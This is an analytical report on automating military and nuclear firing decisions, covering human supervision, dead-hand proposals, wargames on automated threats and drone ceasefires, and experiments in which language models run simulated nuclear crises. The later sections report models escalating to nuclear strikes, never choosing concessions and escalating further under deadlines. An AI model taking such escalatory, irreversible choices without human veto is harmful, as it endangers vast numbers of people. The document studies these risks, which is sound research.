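Two American nuclear specialists, Lowther and McGiffin (2019), argue in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* that the United States should go further because new weapons leave the president too little time. Soviet bombers would have taken hours to arrive in the 1950s. Land-based missiles cut that to about 30 minutes and submarine missiles to about 15, and a hypersonic cruise missile might take six minutes. In that time, the United States would have to detect the attack, choose a response and send the order. They suggest an AI system could do all of this,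 choosing among responses the president had approved in advance.

Field points out that this system, unlike Perimeter, might not wait for a nuclear explosion. Not waiting would remove an important protection against false alarms like the one Petrov faced, since explosions on home soil are harder to mistake.

*America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2024) added a bargaining role for the system. After taking office, a president would work through possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would remind the president of the chosen response but leave the decision open. In automatic mode, it would authorise the response itself. In a crisis, the president could switch to automatic and tell the adversary.

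Lowther and McGiffin describe a manual mode that keeps the president in the loop and an automatic mode that takes the president out, but no mode in which the system goes ahead unless the president vetoes it. They would, however, require several differently designed algorithms to agree before a warning went forward, and would call in a human if the algorithms disagreed. This should catch a fault in one algorithm, but not bad data that all of them share. The existing American practice of confirming a launch with both infrared satellites and radar is a better safeguard against bad data.

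O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, disputes the claim about warning time. Over long distances, he says, hypersonic gliders are slower than ordinary ballistic missiles and give more warning, although their landing points are harder to predict. Cruise missiles fired from submarines near the American coast do endanger Washington, but the country has lived with that danger for decades.

O'Brien also expects an automatic system to work worst when a government most needs it. Adversaries have a strong incentive to feed it misleading data before a war, and early fighting may destroy its sensors and communications. People would struggle in those conditions too, but he sees no sign that a computer would do better. He prefers cheaper ways to gain time, such as mobile command posts, sealed orders aboard submarines and a presidential aircraft that can refuel in flight.

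Horowitz gave Field three more objections. Nobody has real data on nuclear attacks to train such a system. Officers may trust its warnings too readily. The United States does not need to respond within minutes, because enough of its weapons would survive a first strike to retaliate later. Lowther and McGiffin reply that relying on retaliation means accepting that the first strike has already killed many Americans.

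That reply is true, but it does not show that an automatic launch would save those people. A quick launch cannot stop missiles already in flight. It could save lives mainly by deterring the attack, or perhaps by destroying weapons the enemy has not yet fired. If an enemy already expects American submarines to retaliate, automation adds little deterrence while increasing the risk of a launch on a false alarm. The argument for automation is stronger when a country's weapons or leaders might not survive a first strike.

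### An automated threat over Estonia

Schwartz and Horowitz asked whether automation could also help an aggressor. A threat of nuclear war to keep conquered land is hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite retaliation. Using automation to remove the option of backing down ought to matter more here than in defence against a nuclear attack.

In their scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member that Britain has promised to defend. President Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia. In one version, Putin will make the final decision. In the other, he announces that "Russia's artificial intelligence systems would automatically launch a nuclear weapon" if they detect such an attack. A computer, rather than Putin, would then make the final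 decision, and British and American intelligence have confirmed that the system is on.

The first study, in September 2023, involved 800 members of the British public, about half of whom read each version. The second, in February 2024, involved about 1,060. For the third, in October 2024, 117 members of the British Parliament read both versions in random order. The MPs' averages come from *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), an earlier version of the paper.

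| Effect of automating the threat | Public, first study | Public, second study | MPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of Russian nuclear use if NATO attacks | Up 12.3 points | Up | 38.5% to 39.1%, not significant |
| Estimated chance of accidental nuclear use if NATO holds back | Up more than 13 points | Up | 26.3% to 28.2%, not significant |
| Willingness to defy the threat | Down (strong opposition rose from 10.9% to 20%) | No significant change | Support down about 9 points |

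Automation thus made the threat more believable to the public but not to MPs, though it made MPs less willing to defy it. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), a later article by the same researchers, summarises the work as showing that automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down, but only the first study shows both effects.

The nine-percentage-point drop among MPs was roughly ten people. On the full seven-point scale, automation moved the MPs' average by only 0.18. Replacing a vague warning with an explicit nuclear threat moved it by 0.39, even when Putin kept the final decision. Much of the pressure therefore came from the nuclear threat itself. Many people also remained willing to resist an explicit threat. In the first study, 42 to 47 per cent of the public still supported using missiles or strike aircraft.

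No group in these studies read about a system that a named person could stop, so the studies provide only indirect evidence about supervision. The first study compared a leader in the loop with a machine that makes the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz dropped the sentence about the final decision from the later studies because a real system might have an override. Readers of those versions could imagine humans either on the loop or out of it. Automation still made the threat more believable to the public in the second study, which suggests that a threat can gain credibility without ruling out human intervention.

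#### Does the theory explain the results?

A frightening machine gives people a reason to comply only if complying makes them safer. Let q be the chance of a nuclear attack if they defy the threat and r the chance if they comply. If an attack would cost them L and complying costs them C, they should comply when:

(q − r) × L > C

In the first study, automation raised q by 12.3 points and r by slightly more than 13. Both appear to be estimated percentage chances, since both are expressed that way in the MPs' results. The gap between them therefore stayed about the same or shrank slightly. By this reasoning, automation should not have made people more willing to comply, but it did.

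Among MPs, the gap was 12.2 points when Putin made the decision (38.5 minus 26.3) and 10.9 when the machine did. The change is too small to mean much, but it is in the opposite direction to the theory's prediction. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of an accident could also push people to back down. In a strict calculation, that fear should make them less likely to back down, because an accident that can happen whether or not they do is not a reason to give in.

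They offer two explanations for the MPs' behaviour. MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for an unfamiliar machine and chosen what looked like the cautious course. This explanation works only if they were mainly unsure what the machine would do if defied. Alternatively, MPs may have thought an unprecedented automated threat would be an easier excuse for backing down. Johnson similarly argues that stepping back looks less like losing a test of will when the danger comes from something outside both leaders' control. In the formula, a good excuse lowers C, so people could give in without thinking an attack any more likely.

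The loss from an attack, L, might also have changed. People may have imagined that a machine would keep firing after its first missile, whereas they could hope to negotiate with Putin. Or they may not have compared q and r at all, and may have wanted less fighting near a nuclear-armed computer because they had just read about one.

Support could also fall while the average gap stayed the same, if automation widened the gap for people who were close to changing their minds and narrowed it for people who were not. In the first study, perceived credibility accounted statistically for a little over a quarter of the effect on willingness to defy, so much of the effect could have other explanations. Researchers could test them by telling some people that the machine almost never fires by mistake. If people weigh q against r, this should make them more willing to comply.

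Whatever the reason, the threat moved some people in the direction its maker wanted, with no obvious extra political backlash. In the first study, an automated threat did not significantly increase support for military spending or opposition to nuclear disarmament, compared with the same threat under Putin's control. But many respondents already saw Russia as a serious threat, so their answers had little room to change.

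### Can a rival see the setting?

The people in these studies knew the machine was on because the researchers told them. Real governments would rarely be as certain. From a patrol plane, a destroyer in automatic mode looks the same as one whose officer must approve each shot, and the captain can change the setting in seconds. In RAND's wargame, players raised their machines' autonomy to signal resolve, but such a signal works only if the other side notices and understands it.

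Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that a government could stage a test, make a public announcement or send a private message. A test shows that a system can work, but not that it is currently switched on. An announcement could easily be false. Letting a rival inspect the software would be more convincing, but would also help the rival fool or disable the system.

A threat can work even if the other side doubts it. In the earlier game of chicken, suppose B thinks A would go to war 5 per cent of the time if A's leaders decided and 95 per cent of the time if a machine did. B backs down once the chance of war is above about 18 per cent, so it will back down if it thinks there is a 15 per cent chance that the machine is on. This also makes bluffing attractive, because A could announce the machine but leave it off to avoid the risk of an accident. B knows this, and may lower its estimate of the chance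 that the machine is on until the threat stops working.

Uncertainty could also make a rival act more aggressively. In 2023, researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, examined this through crisis games, described in *Algorithmic Stability*. The 29 players each had at least ten years of experience in national security. They played Green, a nuclear power whose ally Orange was in a dispute with another nuclear power, Purple. The researchers randomly divided the players into groups, some of which learned how far Purple used AI in its military and government, while others knew only that it had AI. The organisers had fixed Purple's moves in advance so that the crisis would escalate.

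In the first round, players chose three responses from a menu of 24. The second round began with limited strikes on Orange that also killed four Green advisers. In the third, Purple launched widespread conventional attacks, including on Green's early-warning radars, and threatened to use nuclear weapons.

| Stage | Purple's AI known | Purple's AI unknown | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
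| First round: choice and strength of responses | More of the mildest signals | More medium-strength probing | No |
| Military targets | Favoured systems that support decisions | Favoured weapons | No |
| Second and third rounds: estimated nuclear risk | Similar | Similar | No |
| Third round: military response | Limited strikes | Stronger conventional attacks | Yes |

Players who did not know about Purple's AI argued that a stronger attack would show resolve and end the fighting sooner, while those who knew tried to leave Purple a way to stop. If the difference is real, a government that hides how its military AI works may provoke a stronger attack once fighting has begun, even if it is not trying to deter anyone with automation.

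The evidence for that is weak. CSIS made at least six comparisons, and one reached statistical significance. If there were no real effects and the comparisons were independent, six tests at the usual 5 per cent level would produce at least one false positive about 26 per cent of the time. Players also discussed the crisis together, so their choices were not fully independent. The players who knew about Purple's AI also seem to have learned that the two sides were evenly matched, and reassurance about that balance could explain the result just as well as knowing about the AI.

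The CSIS games are relevant to what happens when a rival's AI is hard to see. They do not compare supervised with unsupervised weapons, because CSIS did not vary whether anyone could stop Purple's weapons, and its players assumed that humans would still make the main decisions.

### A threat that someone can still stop

A government could keep a supervisor on the loop and still threaten its rival with a machine. The supervisor makes an attack less certain, but the threat can deter even if the attack is not certain. The next table combines B's values from the game of chicken with invented chances of war. It includes the risk that A's machine starts a war by mistake even though B has backed down.

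| A's arrangement | Chance of war if B stands firm | Chance of war if B backs down | B's expected result from standing firm | B's expected result from backing down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | 5% | 0% | 4.5 | −10 |
| Human on the loop | 30% | 1% | −23 | −10.9 |
| Human out of the loop | 95% | 3% | −94.5 | −12.7 |

If B would stand firm only when A has a human in the loop, removing the human makes B back down. If the supervised machine is already frightening enough to make B back down, removing the supervisor gains A nothing and triples the chance of an accidental war after B has complied. If B stands firm anyway, perhaps because it misunderstood the threat or its public would not let it give in, war follows 30 per cent of the time with a supervisor and 95 per cent without one.

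A leader who would never order an attack might still fail to cancel one. The leader may have only a few minutes, be out of contact or find it easier to do nothing, so the middle row has a higher chance of war than the top one. But if B believes that the supervisor will always step in, the threat is no stronger than if a leader had to order the attack. In this example, the threat fails once the chance of war after defiance falls below about 19 per cent.

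A better supervisor therefore weakens some threats more than others. Leaders who threaten to retaliate after a nuclear attack, and would want to do so, can let the machine proceed if the attack is real and stop it if the warning is false. If they have time to tell the two apart, their veto prevents many accidents and weakens the deterrent only slightly. The same veto would reduce the credibility of an aggressor's threat much more. In the Estonia scenario, Putin would have good reason to stop the launch even if NATO really had crossed his line, because a nuclear attack could destroy his own country too.

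### If both sides automate

Giving up human control works as a threat only if the other government can still back down. If both governments commit themselves to incompatible demands before learning what the other has done, they bring about the worst outcome for both. Because committing first is an advantage, each also has a reason to switch its machines to automatic early in a crisis, when it knows least about what the other intends.

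Suppose Russia's system launches nuclear weapons if NATO sends strike aircraft to Estonia, and a NATO system sends strike aircraft if Russian troops cross the border. A Russian patrol that crossed the border by mistake could then start a nuclear war, even though both systems were working as intended and each government had expected the other to give way. If humans supervised the systems, either side could still stop its own, but each would want the other to do so first.

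Two systems that only retaliate are less dangerous together, because neither fires until it detects an attack. They still expose each country to the other's mistakes. If each machine has a 1 per cent chance of launching on a false alarm during a crisis, the chance that at least one launches is about 2 per cent. The other machine would then detect a real attack and retaliate. If only one side had automated, the other side's leaders could ask whether a single missile was a mistake before deciding what to do.

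Supervisors who each caught 70 per cent of false alarms would cut that risk from about 2 per cent to 0.6 per cent. They would be much less likely to stop the second launch, because the warning that prompted it would be true. Nearly all the benefit comes from the supervisors of the machine that makes the first mistake, so a country that keeps its own supervisors still depends on its rival's supervisors.

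## Stopping and reversing a crisis

A government that lets machines make some of its firing decisions, whether for speed or as a threat, may later want to back out of a fight. To do so, it must stop its own weapons and convince its rival that it means to stop. A human supervisor with a working radio link makes the weapons easier to stop. Convincing the rival is hard with or without a supervisor, because the rival can seldom tell whether a person or a machine made a given decision.

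### Five acts of de-escalation

Governments can calm a crisis in five main ways, and removing the human affects each of them differently.

| Act | Human on the loop | Human out of the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Holding fire at one target | Possible within the intervention window | Possible only if the weapon's rules already exclude the target |
| Pausing all fire for a time | Possible while the supervisor has contact | Possible between shots if a crew can reach the controls; otherwise only when a preset time limit runs out |
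| Recalling forces | Possible while the supervisor has contact | Impossible until contact returns, though commanders can keep back weapons they have not launched |
| Signalling restraint | The supervisor can spare a target, but the rival may not know that a person chose to | The machine follows earlier orders, so leaders must signal in other ways |
| Explaining an error or paying compensation | Possible, but the rival may ask why the supervisor did not step in | Possible, but the government must explain why it activated a weapon nobody could stop |

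A human can be out of the loop for each shot and still be able to order a pause. The captain of a destroyer in automatic mode cannot stop an individual launch, but can switch the mode off between launches when word of a truce arrives. Nobody can switch off automatic mode on a drone beyond radio range.

A rival learns less from an decision to hold fire when a machine makes it. Suppose government B thinks government A is equally likely to want calm or a fight. A's officers would spare B's patrol plane 90 per cent of the time if A wanted calm and 30 per cent of the time if it wanted a fight. When the plane returns safely, B can raise its estimate that A wants calm from 50 to 75 per cent. But if a machine with fixed rules would have spared the plane 60 per cent of the time in either case, its return tells B nothing about what A wants.

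Slow decisions also leave time for diplomacy. The Forge argues that human deliberation helped leaders contain the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, the Able Archer scare of 1983 and the Kargil conflict of 1999. People lower in the chain of command were not always so deliberate. *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (Keating, 2026) recounts how the captain of the Soviet submarine B-59 nearly fired a nuclear torpedo during the Cuban crisis, after American depth charges hit his vessel and he could not reach Moscow. Losing contact with command is dangerous even when a vessel has a crew, although the crew can still change its mind.

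### A ceasefire with drones out of contact

Leys describes how lost contact could wreck a ceasefire. In his scenario, the United States sends a handful of autonomous submersibles into the South China Sea with orders to sink any Chinese navy ship they encounter. Each side then destroys much of the other's satellite communications. Two weeks later the United Nations brokers a ceasefire, and during the talks one of the submersibles sinks a Chinese cruiser. American officials have to admit they cannot call the submersibles off until they restore their satellites, and China breaks off the negotiations.

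The admission matters as much as the sinking. Schelling observed that a threat must come with a believable assurance, since a rival gains nothing by giving in if the attack will come anyway. Leys compares the submersibles to the Japanese soldiers who fought on after the Second World War. Those soldiers were too isolated to do much harm, so Japan's promise of peace remained believable, but a government cannot credibly promise peace while its submersibles can still sink cruisers.

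A smaller, hypothetical case shows what commanders could do about the problem. One side launches 12 drones at 10:00. Each can hunt for enemy ships for eight hours and has a 5 per cent chance per hour of finding and attacking one. The two governments then agree a ceasefire that starts at 14:00, when the drones have four hours of fuel left.

| Arrangement | Hours of hunting after 14:00, all drones together | Chance of at least one attack |
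|---|---|---|
| All 12 in contact; recall takes 15 minutes | 3 | 14% |
| Nine in contact, three not | 14.25 | 52% |
| None in contact; all stop attacking at 15:00 | 12 | 46% |
| None in contact; no time limit | 48 | 91% |

If supervisors lose contact with three of the twelve drones, an attack is more likely than not, even when they quickly recall the other nine. A preset time limit prevents attacks slightly more often than this partial recall, and it works with humans out of the loop.

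The governments could instead start the ceasefire at 18:00, when the last drone runs out of fuel, but this would allow four more hours of fighting. Waiting would not have helped with Leys's submersibles, which were still hunting after two weeks. The drones' owner could also warn the other side which waters to avoid. A warning reveals where the drones are and may sound like a threat, but it shows good faith before anyone dies. In Leys's scenario, American officials disclose the problem only after the cruiser has sunk.

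### Would a machine recognise restraint?

Militaries often signal restraint by doing less than expected, as when a warship turns away or a fighter breaks off its radar lock. Such acts are ambiguous, because a ship that turns away may be moving to a better firing position. People interpret them using context that radar does not show, such as a speech the night before or a message sent through an ambassador. A weapon that classifies targets by speed, course and radar emissions lacks that context unless someone supplies it.

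RAND concluded from its work on deterrence that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding human signals, especially signals meant to de-escalate. Johnson told Keating that an AI built around fixed goals may miss chances to de-escalate even when it works properly, because its designers did not equip it to build trust.

An adversary may also read an AI system's actions as a signal its owners did not intend. Stephen Herzog, a nonproliferation specialist at the Middlebury Institute, gave Keating an example in which the United States tries to hit a Chinese target with a long-range missile carrying a conventional warhead. The launch fails, and an AI battle-management system reassigns the strike to a submarine just off the Chinese coast. That makes military sense, but it could leave Chinese leaders seconds instead of minutes to judge whether they were under nuclear attack. A human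 supervisor with a veto would help only if they considered how the new launch would look to Chinese leaders.

There is little evidence that AI would miss signals of restraint more often than people do. People miss both restraint and warnings, and American officials badly misjudged China in 1950. Futurism reports that Schneider, who runs the Hoover wargames, told Politico that AI seems to understand "escalation, but not de-escalation", and that nobody really knows why. However, *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed states in a border crisis, and the states avoided war over several turns, though they staged nuclear demonstrations. Neither Schneider's comment nor this experiment shows how an AI-controlled missile battery would respond to a ship that turns away.

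### The case for a machine that can wait

The opposing argument is that machines could make restraint easier. A machine feels no fear or anger, and an uncrewed ship can take the first hit and wait to see what follows. But a ship piloted remotely by a human could also take the first hit, so only the absence of fear and anger depends on letting a machine decide.

Suppose a commander rates the loss of a crewed ship at 100, the loss of an uncrewed one at 5 and the harm of shooting down an innocent aircraft at 40. If p is the chance that an approaching aircraft is attacking, and firing would save the ship, firing makes sense when:

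p × (loss of the ship) > (1 − p) × 40

That means the crewed ship's commander fires once the chance of an attack exceeds about 29 per cent, while the uncrewed ship's commander can wait until it exceeds about 89 per cent.

Leys points out that the American public also reacted far less strongly when China seized a Navy underwater drone in December 2016 than when Iran detained ten US Navy personnel in January of that year.

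A machine's lack of fear is less clearly an advantage, because fear can restrain people as well as provoke them. Keating points out that a commander facing an ambiguous incident has a family that might die in a nuclear war. A firing rule reflects that danger only if somebody writes it in.

Which argument is right therefore depends on choices that engineers and commanders make beforehand. The most important choice is what the weapon does when the evidence is unclear. If it holds fire until something hits it, its lack of fear is useful. If it fires at anything that comes within a set distance, as the destroyer in the strait did, it will shoot as readily as a frightened crew would. It also matters whether news of a truce can reach the weapon and, if not, whether it stops attacking after a set time.

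How long a weapon can hold fire also depends on what it is protecting. A drone patrolling alone can wait, but one guarding an aircraft carrier cannot wait until the carrier is hit. Where waiting is possible, a rule that delays firing also gives a supervisor on the loop more time to notice a conciliatory gesture that the sensors cannot interpret.

### Blaming the machine

If a weapon fires because of a malfunction, the malfunction can give both governments a way to avoid escalation. The government whose weapon fired does not have to defend the act, and the one that suffered the loss does not have to treat it as a deliberate attack.

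Leys imagines a Russian air-defence battery near the Syrian border that shoots down a Turkish military jet carrying prominent politicians. Russia says that the automatic targeting may have malfunctioned, and nobody can check. Turkey demands military action from the United States, its NATO ally. Washington does not want to fight Russia, so whether or not it believes Russia, it can point to the possible malfunction and propose milder measures, such as international inspections or the withdrawal of air-defence batteries from the area. "If there is no one to blame, there is no one to bomb," Leys writes. Leys accepts that leaders might instead hold the weapon's owner responsible and retaliate to protect their credibility.

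A rival has little evidence for judging whether an attack was deliberate, because a government that ordered one also has reason to blame a machine. Leys discusses a proposal from the Defense Science Board to fit autonomous weapons with a "black box" that records why they acted. But the owner would normally control the recording and might alter it, or refuse to share it because it shows how the weapon works. The fighting may also destroy the recording.

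A government's actions after a shot can do more than its statements to convince a rival that the shot was accidental. Suppose the rival initially thinks an accident and a deliberate attack are equally likely. Suppose also that governments ground every weapon of the type after 80 per cent of accidents but only 10 per cent of deliberate attacks, because a government that has just started a fight needs its weapons. If the rival sees the weapons grounded, it should raise its estimate of the probability that the shot was accidental from 50 to 89 per cent.

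The excuse that a weapon fired by itself is most plausible, but also least reassuring, when nobody could have stopped it. Other weapons of the same type might do the same, and a government cannot promise that they won't if it has no way to reach them. A government with a supervisor on the loop has to explain why the supervisor allowed the weapon to fire, but it can switch the system off while it investigates.

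Errors in decision support provide a weaker excuse. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) points out that the near miss with the Chinese ship that spring happened under direct human supervision. If American forces had boarded the ship, Washington could have blamed a chatbot for the false report, but not for the order to board.

Even an honest explanation may not satisfy the victim. Keating notes that the American bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999 set off a diplomatic crisis, even though it was an accident and relations were comparatively friendly at the time. The Forge recommends that governments agree with their adversaries in advance on procedures for malfunctions, so that they do not have to come up with an explanation during a crisis.

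### The Hoover wargame

Stanford's Hoover Institution built a wargame around an accident of this kind. Its archive entry, *AI GONE AWRY Game* (Schneider, Lamparth and Trinkunas, 2024), dates the game to between August 2023 and November 2024. In a later session in autumn 2025, Keating played on the Chinese side, alongside political staffers and China specialists.

Keating's team represented the vice chairs of China's Central Military Commission, who advise President Xi. A naval commander wanted to switch on an AI system that would coordinate the defences of every Chinese ship in the region. It had reached 95 per cent accuracy in tests but had never been in combat. The players approved it only with a human in the loop, so it could not fire without their final order.

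A few days later in the game, the system malfunctioned and fired on an American ship, killing several people aboard. American politicians called for retaliation, and US ships began joint patrols with Taiwan's navy. Intelligence reports suggested that President Trump was close to declaring an alliance with Taiwan and stationing troops there.

The players' caution would have made a Chinese claim of malfunction harder to believe. If a weapon is supposed to need a human order, a rival told that it fired by accident will suspect that somebody ordered it. Players still valued human control, and every group in the session kept humans in the loop, however dangerous the crisis became.

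#### When the American system misfires

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) describes a version with the roles reversed, in which 214 national security experts formed 48 teams to advise the American president. In the first round, they recommended how to use a similar AI defence system on a carrier group near Taiwan. In the second, they learned that the president had switched it on regardless of their advice, and that an American destroyer had fired on Chinese maritime militia boats, causing many casualties.

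The researchers then randomly assigned each team one of two Chinese reactions. In one, China announced it would take control of the sea and airspace around Taiwan. In the other, it condemned the United States but called for calm, and its boats withdrew from around the carrier group. The calmer version was still ambiguous, because China also announced live-fire exercises.

China's reaction affected what the teams did next, which suggests that a victim's restraint can influence the side that made the mistake. The system's accuracy (70 to 85 per cent or 95 to 99 per cent) and its crew's training had no detectable effect on the first-round recommendations. Three language models that played the same game also responded differently to the two versions of China, which suggests that machines do not always miss restraint. However, the briefing described China's conduct in plain words and included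 intelligence on its intentions or deployments, whereas a weapon would have to infer that conduct from sensor data.

Teams were also more likely to act aggressively in the second round if they had done so in the first. The chance was 94 per cent after an aggressive first round and 65 per cent after a de-escalatory one. These figures probably overstate the hostility, because the researchers classed every second-round option except diplomacy and economic incentives as aggressive, even gathering intelligence.

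The game cannot show whether a supervisor's veto makes de-escalation easier. Teams could choose automatic fire or require a human to decide on each shot, but they could not have the machine fire unless somebody stopped it. The machine always made the fatal mistake, so there was no human error to compare it with. The list of responses also left out an apology, compensation and switching the system off, although teams could write these into their plans.

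### Do people forgive a machine's mistake?

No published experiment seems to have tested whether people retaliate less after a machine's error than after the same error by a human. Lin-Greenberg's wargames and survey varied who was aboard the lost aircraft, but not whether a human or a machine had fired at it.

The closest evidence concerns blame. *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2020) asked people to judge a human, an AI system or a robot that had committed a legal offence, either completely autonomously or under supervision. Participants held autonomous agents more responsible than supervised ones and thought they deserved more punishment. The effect was small. Leaving aside variation due to the other factors in each case, supervision explained about 1 per cent of the variation in judgements of responsibility, while the type of agent explained about 35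 per cent.

Having people blame a machine does little for a government if they still blame its leaders as much as they otherwise would. Leys cites a study which found that people held civilian and military leaders no less responsible for bad outcomes when autonomous weapons were used. Neither study measured support for retaliation against another country.

A direct test would ask three groups of people to choose a response to the same shootdown. The first group would read that an officer had fired by mistake, the second that a supervisor had failed to stop the weapon, and the third that nobody could have stopped the weapon. The researchers would need nearly 400 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in support for retaliation from 60 to 50 per cent.

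### Putting the supervisor back

After an accident, or to prevent one, a government could offer to put its humans back on the loop. This might weaken its defences. In the Hoover game, players were told that the AI defence was 25 to 30 per cent more effective in fully autonomous mode. Most of that advantage came from faster firing, so a system that fires unless a human stops it might keep much of the advantage. The less effectiveness a government gives up, the easier the offer is to make, but the weaker it is as evidence of the government's intentions.

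The rival may still be unable to confirm the change from outside. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents, which either could use to announce such a change. Lonergan (2026) notes in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that the agreement includes no means of verification or enforcement. She treats it as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals more transparent to each other.

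A rival can easily check a ship's position, but even an inspector could not be sure for long whether humans were supervising its weapons. If a destroyer leaves a disputed strait, the other government can track it on radar and estimate how long it would need to return. Fewer aircraft then come within range of its missiles, with or without human supervision. Satellites can count drones parked on an airfield, but they cannot show whether a drone in flight will stop attacking if it loses contact with its operators.

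## How language models decide in simulated crises

A destroyer's defence system decides only whether to fire, and the government still decides whether to retaliate, negotiate or withdraw. Researchers have used simulated crises to test how large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, make those government decisions. The model reads a description of the crisis, picks an action for one of the states, reads what happened and picks again. No person in the simulation can stop its choices from taking effect.

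These games take humans out of the loop, even for decisions to use nuclear weapons. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will control those decisions, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). In practice, a model is more likely to advise an official, who may trust its advice too readily. The games give some idea of what that advice might be, but they don't include the official who would receive it.

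### The first comparisons

In 2024 Rivera and colleagues ran a game in which one model played all eight countries. Over 14 simulated days, each country chose among 27 kinds of action, from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models tested escalated at first, although peaceful actions remained more common than escalatory ones, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). GPT-4-Base escalated most. Elbaum and Panter point out in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) that GPT-4-Base was the only one of the five without reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers.

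That game had no human players. Lamparth and colleagues had both models and people play the Taiwan wargame in which an American AI weapon misfires. One version of their study compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with 107 national security experts in 21 teams. GPT-3.5 chose 13 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 did so for eight.

GPT-3.5 chose to let the AI weapon fire automatically more often than the experts did, while GPT-4 more often chose to use it only for targeting. Both models also tended to hold fire unless fired upon, so a model could recommend restraint and still leave the firing decision to a machine. Neither model imitated particular people well. Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change the results.

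### Three models in a nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) paired GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash in simulated crises as leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Newer models have since replaced all three. Each model played each rival six times and a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

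On each turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted the other's next move. It then announced an action and chose the one it would actually take, without seeing the other's choice. The 30 options ran from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities. The models read a description of each option but did not see its numerical rank. Once a model chose an action at the nuclear level, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that an accident would push the action one to three steps higher. Only the side that had the accident knew the escalation was accidental.

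| Highest level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling or higher | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Limited nuclear strike or higher | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Nuclear threat against cities or higher | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Each model filled 14 seats, counting both sides of the game against itself, so 7 per cent is a single case.

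Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of games. That figure may be slightly too high, because the scale ranks a threat against cities above a limited nuclear strike, so a model that made the threat without firing anything would still count as having passed the level of a limited strike. Payne mentions three such threats made before either side had used a nuclear weapon. If neither side used one later in those games, the rate would still be about 80 per cent.

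Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, by the fourth turn of a scenario with a warning of an imminent enemy first strike. GPT-5.2 reached that level twice, both times because an accident escalated the action it had chosen. It had ordered a campaign of nuclear strikes in one game and issued a final nuclear warning in the other. A supervisor might well have stopped the strikes but allowed the warning because it was only a warning, and the accident would then have turned it into all-out nuclear war.

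#### The effect of deadlines

GPT-5.2 escalated further and won more often when a game had a deadline. It reached the level of a limited nuclear strike on one of the six sides it played in open-ended games, and on all eight it played with a deadline. Against the other two models, it lost all four open-ended games but won six of eight with a deadline. The average escalation level of Claude's and Gemini's actions barely changed.

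In one game due to end on turn 20, GPT-5.2's threats went further than its actions for the first 18 turns. On turn 19 it ordered several nuclear strikes. Gemini had just predicted that GPT-5.2 would use only conventional weapons, citing its record of not following through on threats.

The deadlines may not explain all of this, because Payne's scenarios with deadlines also had their own stakes, such as an expected first strike or a plot to overthrow the government. Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, isolated the effect of a known ending in a much simpler game. Two copies of a model repeatedly chose between attacking and doing nothing, and any attack ended the game. The payoff was highest for attacking a passive opponent, followed by mutual peace, then mutual attack, and lowest for being attacked while passive.

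In the last round of such a game, attacking pays whatever the other player does. If both players expect an attack in the tenth round, neither gains lasting peace by holding back in the ninth, so attacking pays there too. The same reasoning runs back to the first round. Players who do not know when the game will end cannot reason this way. Chupilkin ran 80 games of each type with four models:

| Version of the game | Games that ended in war |
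|---|---|
| Two players, unknown end | 65% |
| Two players, known to end after ten rounds | 100% |
| Three players, unknown end | 81.3% |
| Two players who could send messages, unknown end | 42.5% |

Knowing which round was last therefore made war more likely, with everything else held constant. Messages made war less likely, even though they were not binding. A real crisis seldom has a known last round, but an ultimatum or the expected arrival of enemy reinforcements can make leaders feel that it does.

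#### No concessions

Eight of Payne's 30 options were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender. The models never chose any of these in about 650 decisions. They de-escalated only by using less force. The mildest option they chose was to return their forces to their starting positions, which they did 45 times.

The game's rules gave the models reasons not to concede. On each turn, the side that chose the higher-ranked action generally gained territory, and a big enough lead won the game. A side that gave way therefore usually lost territory, unless the other side gave way further. The models did not see the ranks, but they saw the results of earlier turns. A side could also destroy the other's cities and still win, unless both launched all-out nuclear attacks on the same turn.

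The scenarios also discouraged concessions. In one, the models were told that they would lose their allies if they backed down, and in another that survival required "decisive nuclear action". The lack of concessions is therefore weak evidence that these models would refuse a compromise in a crisis where compromising was to their advantage.

### The same question asked five times

Jensen and colleagues tested single decisions instead of whole crises. Their benchmark contains 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. In the escalation scenarios, a model advises a nuclear-armed state and picks one of five options: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. The researchers varied which real country the model advised, and in some versions they added that the country's survival was at stake and mentioned a nuclear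 strike as a possible response. They ran every version five times on each of eight models, which produced about 380,000 answers across all topics.

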